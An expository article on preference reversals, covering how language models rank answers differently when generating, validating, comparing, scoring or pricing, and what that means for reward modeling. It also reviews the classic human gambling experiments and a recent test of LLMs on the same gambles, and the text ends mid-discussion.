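# Preference reversals between generating and judging in language models, and what they mean for reward modeling

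## The different ways of asking a language model what it prefers

A preference reversal occurs when changing only the method of asking systematically changes which of two options ranks higher. Psychologists documented this in people around 1970, in experiments where the same person chose one gamble over another but set a higher price on the one they rejected. Researchers now look for the same effect in large language models, because these models can both write answers and check, compare, score or price existing ones. Developers train language models partly on such judgments, so if the judgments depend on the form of the question, the training does too.

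The word "preference" carries no claim about feelings here. It means a ranking that a model's outputs imply.

### One task in five modes

Suppose someone has missed a meeting and wants to apologize to a colleague by email. Draft A reads, "Sorry I missed the meeting this morning. Could you send me the notes?" Draft B is four times as long. It gives the reason, admits that the colleague had to present alone, and offers to write up the client's questions by tonight. There are several elicitation modes, or forms of question that get a model or a person to reveal a belief or preference, for finding out which draft a model favors. The table shows five of them with invented numbers.

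| Mode | Request to the model | Number it yields | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | Write the apology | Probability of producing exactly this draft | 1 in 10⁶ | 1 in 10²⁴ |
| Validating | Is this draft acceptable, yes or no? | Probability of "Yes" | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Comparing | Which of these two drafts is better? | Probability of picking this draft | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Scoring | Rate this draft from 1 to 10 | Average rating | 7.1 | 7.8 |
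| Pricing | What is the most a sender should pay for this draft? | Average price | $3.00 | $2.50 |

This hypothetical model favors Draft A when it writes or puts a price on drafts, but Draft B when it validates, compares or scores them. The term "judging" covers the last three modes.

To generate an email, a language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole draft is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Draft A has about 15 tokens. If each has a probability of 0.4, the draft's probability is 0.4¹⁵, or about one in a million. Draft B has about 60 tokens, and if each of those also has a probability of 0.4, the draft's probability is only about 1 in 10²⁴, lower than Draft A's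 solely because Draft B is longer.

Validation is measured the same way, but on a much shorter reply. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a question and a candidate answer into one prompt and measure the probability that the next token is "Yes", pooling variants such as "yes" and "YES". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) noted in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* that a model that calls every answer correct will always agree with its own answers. To avoid this problem, they sometimes asked for a deliberately wrong answer, so that the consistent verdict was "False", or had the model pick between two options in random order.

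A researcher can express a model's preferences as prices, either by asking the model to name a figure or by inferring one from its choices among options with price tags. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of models that act as booking agents, inferred prices from choices, and its dollar figures varied considerably with the format of the prompt. Adding a mild client persona raised what Gemma2 9B would implicitly pay for quality from $70 to $215. Having Phi-4 Mini reason in writing before it answered cut its figure from $1,020 to $147. Each model still leaned in the same direction, so a ranking based on prices may be more stable than the prices themselves.

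Repeated calls can also give different answers because language models usually draw tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token. The output can still vary at temperature 0, even though nothing is drawn at random. In a 2025 experiment reported in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The completions differed because a server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which in turn affects the rounding. Once the engineers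 had fixed the order, all 1,000 completions were identical.

A single reply is one draw from a distribution, so asking a model the same question twice in the same mode produces some disagreement. Disagreement between modes is evidence of a preference reversal only if it exceeds this noise floor.

### From judgments to rewards

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for answers that labelers tend to prefer. The usual construction, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in textbook form, adds a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a number instead of a next token. Training it requires some rule that connects the numbers to the labels. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

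P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the two answers. If Draft B has a reward of 1.85 and Draft A has a reward of 1.00, the difference is 0.85, and the formula gives Draft B a 70 percent chance of winning the comparison. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change this probability, because the formula uses only the difference. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the labeler's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.36 if the labeler chose Draft B and 1.21 if the labeler chose Draft A. Training adjusts the rewards to make the total penalty small.

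The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the difference from the labels. If 70 of 100 labels favor Draft B, the best-fitting difference is about 0.85. If the labels split evenly, it is zero, whether the labelers were guessing or half of them answered one form of the question, half answered another, and the two forms produced strong preferences in opposite directions. Bradley-Terry has only one scale, so it represents every disagreement as closeness on that scale.

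Lambert describes the pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels on pairs of answers and fit a reward model to those labels. Finally, the language model acts as the generator and writes answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model grades each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the generator more likely to produce answers with high grades. The preference labels can come from people or from another language model with instructions on how to judge. Labels from a language model are called AI feedback, and many teams use them because human labels are expensive.

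People and models find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and Lambert gives this as a core reason why preference data works so well. The pipeline assumes this difference, so training normally starts with a generator that falls short of the judge's standard. Disagreement among the ways of judging is harder to handle, because the reward model has to follow some ranking and the formula doesn't specify whose.

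### Procedure invariance

Theories of rational choice require equivalent methods of eliciting a preference to yield the same order. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 2006) calls this principle procedure invariance. For example, someone who prefers A to B should also set a higher minimum selling price for A than for B.

Reward modeling relies on the principle whenever it converts one kind of judgment into another. Labelers compare answers, but the reward model trained on their comparisons scores each answer on its own. Some datasets convert in the other direction. Labelers rate each answer separately, and the developers then pair the top-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, a practice that Lambert traces to the UltraFeedback dataset. Both conversions are harmless if scoring and comparing put answers in the same order. If they do not, the choice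 between scoring and comparing determines which order the generator will learn.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, say the field makes a strong assumption that the interface either makes no difference or is designed well enough to draw out stable preferences. Their subjects judged pairs of routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game, with a point off for every move, a point for each coin and 50 points for reaching the goal. One route could earn more points while the other showed better driving decisions. Changing only the wording of the question moved people's answers toward one standard or the other, though the effect was significant only in some settings. The researchers built the routes so that two defensible standards could lead to different choices, which happens less often when people compare single chatbot replies.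 The experiment shows that wording can change the labels while the scoring rules stay fixed, but not how often it does so in ordinary preference data.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, expect labels to carry a real signal when labelers share an understanding of what they are rating, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. They think many tasks where responses clearly differ in quality meet these conditions. They doubt labels for value-laden and ambiguous judgments, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

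The principle applies only to equivalent questions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses a protocol that asks models, without context, which of two values is more important to uphold, then compares the resulting ranking with one derived from choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. A mismatch might be a failure of invariance, but it might also be sensible, because a dilemma supplies facts about stakes and consequences that the abstract question leaves out.

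### Four kinds of disagreement

When two modes rank the drafts differently, a single pair of answers is not enough to tell whether the cause is random noise, an error in one mode, a difference that a perfectly consistent agent would also show, or a systematic reversal.

Answers can be very noisy. In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one annotator rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Averaging over many answers helps, but it does not make the modes comparable, because one may be noisier than another. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) worked out what a person with stable preferences would do if every response contained some random error. Such a person might choose the safer of two gambles 90 percent of the time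 but price it higher only 60 percent of the time. If the error is equally likely to push a response in either direction, stable preferences require only that both rates fall on the same side of 50 percent.

Pooled results can suggest a reversal even when a model favors the same draft in both modes on every prompt. Suppose there are 100 prompts, each with a Draft A and a Draft B. On 60 of them the model leans toward B, picking it in 95 percent of comparisons and scoring it higher 55 percent of the time. On the other 40 it leans toward A, picking B in 40 percent of comparisons and scoring it higher 5 percent of the time. Across all the prompts, B wins 73 percent of the comparisons but only 35 percent of the scorings. This looks like a large reversal, although the model's leaning did not change on any prompt. A convincing test therefore needs to run both modes repeatedly on the same items.

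Plain error is easiest to recognize where an answer key exists. Li and colleagues report that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. The validating answer was wrong, which explains the inconsistency without supposing that the model held two opinions about addition. Errors can also arise in writing an answer, because it takes many steps. *The Future of Facts* (2026) attributes part of the gap between stating facts and checking them to this difference in structure: a check is a decision among a few tokens, while an answer is a long sequence in which difficulty compounds. If each of 200 tokens has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a slip, the chance of at least one slip is 18 percent.

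Language models comparing two options commonly make the error of choosing by position. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) presented each pair of options in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same slot both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one option was plainly superior. It happened in 14 percent of pairs where each option had some advantage, and in 42 percent where the two were about equally valuable. Position thus matters most when the preference is weakest, as it probably is between two decent apology emails. Asking in both orders and averaging the results keeps a bias toward one slot from being mistaken for a preference between the drafts.

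A consistent agent would also give different numbers in different modes, for reasons that have nothing to do with conflict. Asked what it is called when blood flow to the heart is suddenly blocked, it would accept both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" but would say the former far more often. Rodriguez and colleagues, who use this example, derive what the relation between the two modes ought to be. Write V for the probability that the agent validates an answer, G for the probability that it gives this answer to the question, and G′ for the probability that it gives it when the prompt requests an incorrect answer. Then, approximately,

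log(V / (1 − V)) = log G − log G′

A common phrase is likely under both requests, so the subtraction cancels the effect of its frequency and leaves something closer to the agent's belief that the answer is right. This approximation assumes that a phrase's frequency does not depend on whether the agent thinks it is correct. Rodriguez and colleagues could not verify this assumption directly.

One test prompt asks for an email about a pair of boots with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. A Gemma model gave high probabilities to short, generic emails with too few placeholders, but rejected them when validating. Across the candidate emails, the correlation between generating and validating was −0.24. A version of the correction that takes less compute, which subtracts the log probability of the email without a prompt, raised it to 0.64. The average gain over the whole instruction-following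 test was smaller, from 0.16 to 0.44, and on a coding test with a larger model the same correction lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22. Frequency therefore accounts for part of the apparent conflict, and how much varies with the task. The correction doesn't change what a user receives, because the generator still samples from its uncorrected probabilities and is still more likely to produce the short email with missing placeholders.

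A systematic reversal is a disagreement that recurs in the same direction on the same items, exceeds the noise floor in both modes, and is not explained by position, a slip or how common a phrase is. In the invented table, Draft A's lead in generating fails this test because the draft wins by being short. Its lead in pricing might pass if the gap persisted over repeated calls and the model treated the price as a measure of the email's quality.

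Language models thus raise the questions of whether their modes still conflict after controlling for noise, error and frequency, and which mode should count if they do. Experiments can do much to answer the first question. The second is harder because there is no correct answer to check an apology against. Slovic's *The construction of preference* describes a view, developed from research on people, that preferences often form as they are being elicited. If something similar holds for language models, there may be no stored ranking of the two drafts that one mode reveals and another distorts. A developer who picks a mode would then be partly deciding what the ranking will be.

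## Laboratory experiments on preference reversal in people

The view that people form preferences as they answer grew out of experiments with gambles. In the 1960s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that people who chose between bets, or rated how attractive each one was, went mostly by the probabilities. People who put a price on a bet went mostly by the amounts of money. It ought to be possible, then, to design two bets so that the same person would choose one and put the higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, report three experiments with pairs such as this one:

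- P-bet: a 99 percent chance to win $4 and a 1 percent chance to lose $1
- $-bet: a 33 percent chance to win $16 and a 67 percent chance to lose $2

The P-bet offers a high chance of winning a modest prize, and the $-bet offers a modest chance of winning a large one. On average the P-bet pays $3.95 and the $-bet pays $3.94, so someone who cared only about average winnings would have almost no reason to prefer either.

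### Three experiments in Oregon

In the first experiment, which used imaginary stakes, 173 male undergraduates chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. They also rated the strength of each preference on a four-point scale from "slight" to "very strong". After about an hour of other work, they saw the same bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

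The students chose the P-bet about half the time. Most who chose it then asked for more money for the $-bet, and 127 of the 173 students did so for every pair in which they had picked the P-bet. The opposite pattern, choosing the $-bet and asking more for the P-bet, was rare, and 144 students never showed it. Indifference is a poor explanation for the reversals, because students who chose a P-bet reported about the same strength of preference when they later reversed (3.10 on the four-step scale) as when they did not (3.06).

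Selling prices might have exaggerated the effect. People tend to ask more for a bet they own than they would pay to acquire it, and the larger possible payoff of a $-bet lets them raise the price further. Few people would ask much more than $4 for a bet that can pay at most $4, but they might ask $8 for one that could pay $16. In the second experiment, students therefore stated the highest price they would pay to play each bet. There were 49 pairs, again with imaginary stakes, and the results cover 66 students. They priced the $-bets 4 cents below their average payoff, whereas students in the first experiment had priced them $3.56 above it. Predicted reversals were less common than before, though 46 of the 66 students still made them at a higher rate than the opposite kind.

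This difference between buying and selling is hard to reconcile with standard utility theory. The theory allows some reversals with buying prices, because a person who has paid for a bet has less money when playing it, but it rules out reversals with selling prices, even though selling prices produced more reversals in the experiments.

With 49 pairs, the researchers could also see which features of the bets mattered for choices and which mattered for prices. Students chose the P-bet 73 percent of the time when the $-bet carried the larger possible loss, but only 34 percent of the time when it carried the smaller one. The size of the loss made no such difference to prices. The ratio of the two prizes correlated 0.55 with the number of students who priced the $-bet higher, but −0.03 with the number who chose the P-bet.

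The third experiment was designed to make consistent answers as likely as possible. Fourteen students took part individually, played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings, up to $8. They made each choice three times. The third choice was binding, and they were reminded of their earlier answers before making it. They then priced each bet three times in the same way.

To encourage honest prices, the experimenter spun the wheel to generate an offer for the bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for the offered amount. Otherwise the student played it. Under this rule, a student who valued a bet at $4 did best to ask for exactly $4. Asking for $6 could mean missing a $5 offer, and asking for $2 could mean selling the bet for $3. Even so, six of the 14 students reversed every time they had chosen a P-bet, and five more did so some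 of the time.

The table gives the share of all responses that fell into each combination.

| Bet chosen | Bet priced higher | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet | P-bet | .085 | .261 | .250 |
| P-bet | $-bet (predicted reversal) | .425 | .271 | .321 |
| $-bet | P-bet (unpredicted reversal) | .031 | .127 | .048 |
| $-bet | $-bet | .459 | .341 | .381 |

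Careless answers would produce reversals in both directions, so the important comparison is between the two middle rows. Lichtenstein and Slovic made the point with a simple error model. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the P-bet, whichever way the question comes, and allow one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. If a, b, c and d are the four shares in a column from top to bottom, the model implies

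p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left side cannot exceed 0.25 for any probability, but the three experiments gave values between 0.27 and 0.32. The model comes closest at p = 0.5, where predicted and unpredicted reversals should be equally common. In the first experiment, their frequencies were 0.425 and 0.031, respectively.

Afterwards the experimenter interviewed 11 of the 14 students from the third experiment and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. The experimenter gave the others a stronger argument, known as a money pump. The experimenter, who owns both bets, sells the student the $-bet at the student's own price, say $6. The student would rather play the P-bet, so agrees to swap. The experimenter then buys the P-bet back at the student's price, say $4. The student is now $2 poorer without either bet having been played,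 and the cycle can start again. Three students changed their answers after hearing this. Two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

### A casino and two skeptical economists

Results from college students playing for small sums are easy to doubt. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972; journal version 1973), Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer running the game. The 44 people who finished included seven dealers, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot. They played with their own money, mostly at 5 or 10 cents a chip, and the largest loss was $82.75. When players chose the P-bet from a favorable pair, they priced the $-bet higher 81 percent of the time, but when they chose the $-bet, they priced the P-bet higher only 10 percent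 of the time.

The casino game also included mirror-image bets that lost money on average, which players could pay the dealer to take over. If people start from the most prominent amount of money, they should focus on the $-bet's large loss and pay too much to avoid it, even after choosing to play it over the P-bet. This happened in 76 percent of the cases where it could, compared with 20 percent for the opposite pattern. The result counts against the idea that people ask high prices simply out of bargaining habit or because they enjoy playing, since both motives would have made them pay less to avoid a bet.

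However, the evidence from unfavorable bets is weaker than it appears from the percentages. Lichtenstein and Slovic excluded 182 of the 530 pairs of unfavorable bets, nearly all because a player had priced one bet as worth having and the other as worth avoiding. In 134 of the excluded pairs, the player put a positive price on the $-bet, which is the reverse of the predicted mistake.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott hoped to show that the effect would disappear under proper economic controls. They considered several explanations that would leave economic theory intact. Subjects might not think carefully when the stakes were imaginary, winnings from early bets might change their appetite for later ones, or they might suspect the earlier experimenters, who were psychologists, of deceiving them. Grether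 and Plott designed their experiments to rule out such explanations, but the reversals persisted. Among students who chose the P-bet, 56 percent priced the $-bet higher when the stakes were imaginary, and 70 percent did so when the stakes were real.

This suggests that payment did not eliminate reversals. Economists often cite it as evidence that incentives make reversals worse, which goes too far, because the percentage is calculated only among people who chose the P-bet and can rise when fewer people choose it. If 50 people out of 100 choose the P-bet and 28 of them reverse, the rate is 56 percent. If payment leads only 40 to choose it and the same 28 reverse, the rate is 70 percent, with no increase in the number of reversals.

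### Using a sure sum to locate the inconsistency

A reversal alone doesn't show where the inconsistency lies. A person might choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Or their choices might be consistent with each other but not with the prices they set. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these possibilities in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990).

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also tested whether reversals might be a side effect of the payment rule. Economists had pointed out that the random-offer procedure guarantees honest prices only if people obey certain axioms of expected utility theory. The new experiment therefore used prices only to rank the bets. A participant who won the chance to play for money would play either the bet they had chosen from a pair or the one they had priced higher. People still chose the safer bet 74 percent of the time but priced it higher only 34 percent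 of the time. The standard reversal made up 45 percent of responses and the opposite reversal 4 percent.

To diagnose a reversal, the experimenters added a sure sum of money, X, and asked people to choose between it and each bet. Suppose someone chooses the P-bet over the $-bet but prices the $-bet at $6 and the P-bet at $3.50, and X is $4. If their choices agreed with their prices, they would take the $-bet over $4 and $4 over the P-bet. If they do both, these choices and the original one form a circle, so the choices are inconsistent with one another. If they instead take $4 over the $-bet, they priced the $-bet too high, judged by their own choices. If they take the P-bet over $4, they priced the P-bet too low. The analysis covers reversals in which X fell between the two prices.

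| $-bet or X? | P-bet or X? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-bet | X | Circular choices | 10.0% |
| X | X | $-bet overpriced | 65.5% |
| $-bet | P-bet | P-bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| X | P-bet | Both mispriced | 18.4% |

About 84 percent of these reversals involved an overpriced $-bet. This is evidence against regret theory, which says that people weigh what they get against what they would have got from the other option. The theory can explain reversals because it allows circular choices, but only a tenth of the reversals involved such choices.

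Some of the overpricing may come from selection. The table includes only people who priced the $-bet above X, so if prices vary at random, it favors people who happened to price that bet high. But the same selection favors people who happened to price the P-bet low, and underpriced P-bets are far less common. Prices for $-bets are plausibly noisier than prices for P-bets, since they have much more room to vary, but they would have to be a good deal noisier for selection to explain the gap.

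### Why prices follow the prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward. For the P-bet in the opening example, the adjustment from $4 is tiny, so it is hard to get wrong. For the $-bet, people have to adjust from $16 to about $4, and most adjust too little. Some students appeared to multiply the prize by the chance of winning and forget the loss, which gives $3.96 for the P-bet and $5.28 for the $-bet. People choosing between the bets have no such starting point, because they can compare the two feature by feature.

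Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman generalized this into a principle they called scale compatibility, under which people give more weight to a feature that is in the same units as their answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so the prize counts for more in pricing than in choosing. The principle also predicts reversals without gambles. Tversky and his colleagues offered people a choice between, for example, $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment about three quarters of the time, but put a higher price on the later, larger one about three quarters of the time. An explanation based on how people handle probabilities cannot account for this reversal.

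Choosing may have its own bias. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012, first published in 1988) describes a prominence effect, in which people give extra weight to the feature they consider most important when they choose. In one problem, a road safety program would hold annual deaths to 500 for $55 million, and another would hold them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67 percent of participants took the program that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same programs with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4 percent of them gave a figure implying that they preferred the program that saved more lives at the costs shown to the first group.

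The prominence effect is a reason to distrust choices, just as scale compatibility is a reason to distrust prices. A person choosing between the programs can decide that lives come first without working out that the extra cost is about $600,000 per life. A person filling in the blank has to weigh lives against money. Because the missing value was an amount of money, scale compatibility may also have led people to give cost more weight, and this example cannot separate the two effects.

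### Judging one option at a time

In the classic experiments, people chose between two bets shown together but priced each bet alone, so both the task and the presentation changed. One of the Oregon students attributed his reversal to the change in presentation, saying that his assessment of the $-bet changed "because it wasn't being compared with something."

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews studies that isolate this second change. In one, participants imagined hiring a programmer who could write in a special language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Participants who saw both candidates offered the more experienced one $33,200 and the other $31,200. Participants who saw only the more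 experienced candidate offered $26,800, while those who saw only the other offered $32,700. All participants answered by giving the salary they would pay, so a change in response scale cannot explain the reversal.

Hsee and colleagues' explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that some features are hard to judge in isolation. Students know what a 4.9 average means, but few know whether 70 programs in KY is a lot until they see someone with 10. How easily a judge can evaluate a feature depends on how much the judge knows about the range of possible values. Two business school applicants with admission test scores of 610 and 590 will look equally good to separate judges who know only that the average is 500. If the judges believe the average is 600, one applicant will look good and the other bad.

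This hypothesis seems to make the wrong prediction for gambles. A probability is easy to judge alone because people know it runs from 0 to 1, while a prize of $16 might seem large or small depending on the alternatives. Evaluating the bets separately should therefore favor the P-bet, but the $-bet gains when people price them one at a time. Attractiveness ratings fit the hypothesis better, because people rely on the probabilities when rating bets, much as they do when choosing. The dollar scale probably favors the $-bet enough to outweigh any advantage the P-bet gets from being seen alone. The hiring study may be a closer analogy for scoring and comparing written answers, since those scores are usually not in units of money.

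### Noise as a rival explanation

The error model that Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected assumes that everyone makes errors at the same rate on every pair, but people are surely more likely to err when they value the options almost equally. Some economists go further and suppose that a person's tastes vary from moment to moment. This can produce a one-sided pattern of reversals even if neither choosing nor pricing is biased. For example, a person might have three equally likely moods, valuing the P-bet and the $-bet at $2 and $1 in the first, $4 and $3 in the second, and 50 cents and $10 in the third. A choice happens within a single mood, so this person picks the P-bet two times out of three. Two prices given at different times come from separate moods, and the P-bet has the higher price in only three of the nine combinations. But this explanation requires strange moods, and it is hard to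 believe that someone would sometimes sell a 99 percent chance of $4 for 50 cents.

O'Donoghue and colleagues make weaker assumptions. Their rule that both rates must fall on the same side of 50 percent holds for a population as well as for one person if tastes are spread symmetrically and are unrelated to how error-prone people are. They applied this test to 323 published comparisons of choices with valuations. In 72 percent of the comparisons, people favored the safer option more when choosing than when valuing, as expected from the older literature. But the two rates fell on opposite sides of 50 percent in only 45 percent of the comparisons, and clearly enough to rule out sampling error in only 20 percent.

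The test is so lenient that even the first Oregon experiment would not count against stable preferences, although predicted reversals there outnumbered unpredicted ones by almost 14 to 1. The students chose the P-bet 51 percent of the time, which is too close to half to show which bet most of them preferred. In principle, most of them could have slightly preferred the $-bet, priced it accurately and chosen almost at random. But they did not describe their preferences as slight, and in the second experiment the students' choices closely followed the size of the possible losses, with a correlation of 0.82 across the 49 pairs, which random choices would not produce. The losses had no comparable effect on prices, so people appear to weigh the same facts differently when choosing than when pricing, and noise in choosing doesn't explain that difference.

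O'Donoghue and colleagues also got a different result when they used more detailed data. In 424 experiments where the same people had made choices and given valuations, the forgiving test rejected stable preferences 12 percent of the time. The researchers then linked each person's choice to that person's own valuation and assumed that tastes and errors follow normal distributions. With this method, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 percent of 84 groups of experiments. The forgiving test had therefore missed real differences, unless the assumption of normal distributions produced the additional rejections. That is possible because the valuations were somewhat skewed.

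Surprisingly, choosing made people more cautious than valuing did in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half. It tended to make them more cautious when they compared a sure amount with a lottery that had two outcomes, and less cautious when the lottery had three. This undermines the general rule that people are more cautious when they choose than when they give valuations. It is weaker evidence about the overpricing of $-bets, because these participants named a single amount that would make two options equal rather than pricing a P-bet and a $-bet separately. Some experiments that do use the classic bets have found that, with repetition and feedback, reversals become about equally common in both directions, which is what random error would produce. Experience may therefore reduce the bias without removing the random error.

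### Constructed preference

According to Slovic's thesis of constructed preference, people come to a question with goals and some knowledge, but often without a finished ranking of the options. The form of the question influences which of several methods they use to simplify the decision. They start from the prize when asked for a price, but look for a deciding feature when asked to choose.

One possible explanation of how people construct preferences is query theory, which Composto, Duncan and colleagues review in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*. The theory holds that people put a series of questions to their own memory, and that the answers to the first question make it harder to recall answers to the next. An owner asked for a selling price might think first of reasons to keep the bet, and a buyer of reasons to keep the money. The two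 could then arrive at different prices even if they started with the same knowledge and tastes.

The main alternative is that people have stable preferences and one of the methods measures them badly. Economists who compare single choices with lists of prices often interpret their results this way, and some treat the single choice as the standard. The experiment with the sure sum cannot show which view is right. Calling the $-bet overpriced assumes that choices reveal what it is worth. Someone who trusted prices more could say that the same answers show people choosing the $-bet too rarely.

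Some evidence counts against the most extreme version of the thesis, in which people invent a preference from nothing each time. In the middle half of the groups that O'Donoghue and colleagues analyzed, the lower bound on the correlation between the preferences behind a person's choices and those behind their valuations ranged from 0.31 to 0.42, so the two sets of preferences were related. The classic experiments also used bets with nearly equal average payoffs, chosen because they were likely to produce reversals, so their results are a poor guide to how often people would reverse when one option is far better.

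The interviews in Oregon are just as ambiguous. The students who changed their answers under pressure may have discovered what they had preferred all along, or they may have formed a new preference that satisfied the interviewer. Repeating both tasks many times with the same person would help, but people remember their earlier answers and may repeat them to seem consistent. A language model is much easier to test this way because it can answer the same question a thousand times in separate conversations, with no memory of its earlier answers.

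## Experiments in which language models choose one option and price another higher

In 2026 a preregistered experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 on the classic gambles. In some calls a model chose between a P-bet and a $-bet, and in others it saw one bet and named a selling price. Every call was a new conversation. The write-up is posted online but is still a work in progress.

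The experiment used 28 pairs of gambles, some with nearly equal average payoffs and some in which one bet had a modest advantage, plus eight pairs that served as a check. Each pair came with three questions (which bet to choose, what price to put on the P-bet, and what price to put on the $-bet). The main format gave probabilities as decimals, and a second gave them as fractions. A third kept the decimals but framed the task in terms of owning the bets, as a selling price does. Each model answered every question ten times in each format at both the lowest and the highest reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. This required 6,480 calls per model and 25,920 in all.

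In the eight check pairs, one bet dominated the other, meaning that it was at least as good in every respect and better in some, as a 60 percent chance of $12 dominates a 50 percent chance of $10. A model that mixed up the bets or misread the question would get these pairs wrong too, and the models seldom did. A general inability to compare gambles is therefore unlikely to explain inconsistency in the main pairs. The checks can't separate bias from random error, because both cause fewer mistakes when one bet is plainly better.

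### The inconsistency rate

Let p be the share of choices that go to the P-bet, and q the share of price comparisons in which the P-bet gets the higher price. Two prices within 25 cents of each other count as a tie, and half of each tie goes to either bet. If someone draws one choice and one pair of prices at random, the chance that they disagree is

inconsistency rate = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The first term is the rate of the classic reversal, in which the model chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet higher. The second is the rate of the opposite reversal, in which it chooses the $-bet but prices the P-bet higher. Suppose a model chooses the P-bet 80 percent of the time, so p = 0.8. It prices the $-bet higher 60 percent of the time and the P-bet higher 30 percent of the time, and the prices tie in the other 10 percent. Splitting the ties evenly gives q = 0.35. The first term is then 0.8 ×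 0.65 = 0.52, the second is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07, and the inconsistency rate is their sum, 0.59.

Random pairing might exaggerate the conflict, so the author also reports a lower bound, |p − q|, which is 0.45 here. Out of 100 choices, 80 favor the P-bet, but only 35 out of 100 price comparisons do. Even if all 35 are paired with choices of the P-bet, the other 45 choices of the P-bet must be paired with prices that favor the $-bet.

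These are the averages over the four models in the main format.

| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chose P-bet, priced $-bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose $-bet, priced P-bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

All four models were more consistent at the highest setting, with Claude improving the most and GPT-5.5 the least. Visible replies were also about ten times longer on average at that setting. But Gemini improved even though its replies stayed at around 50 tokens, so longer replies don't fully explain the improvement.

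An inconsistency rate of 48.4 percent is close to the 50 percent that a model would score by answering every question at random. Chance also affects the lower bound. With only ten answers to each question, a model that chose at random and drew both prices from the same range would get a lower bound of about 0.16 on average.

The direction of the disagreements is better evidence, because random errors of this kind would be equally common in both directions. Subtracting the opposite term from the classic one leaves p − q, which averages 29 percentage points at the lowest setting and 20 at the highest. The same gap was 39 points in the first Oregon experiment and 27 in the third, so the models' disagreements run in the same direction as the students', and to a similar degree.

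It is harder to say whether the models reverse. O'Donoghue and colleagues showed that stable preferences with symmetric errors require p and q to fall on the same side of one half, and the example with 0.8 and 0.35 fails that test. The inconsistency rate equals 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2), which exceeds 50 percent exactly when p and q fall on opposite sides of one half. Both averages in the table are below 50 percent. A model that chose the P-bet 82 percent of the time on every pair, and priced it higher 52.5 percent of the time, would produce classic and opposite terms of 39.0 and 9.5 percent. These almost exactly match the figures for the lowest setting, and this model would not have reversed on any pair. Many mixtures of pairs that reverse and pairs that don't would also give similar averages. The test has to be run on each pair separately, and ten answers per question are too few for that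 when the true share is close to one half.

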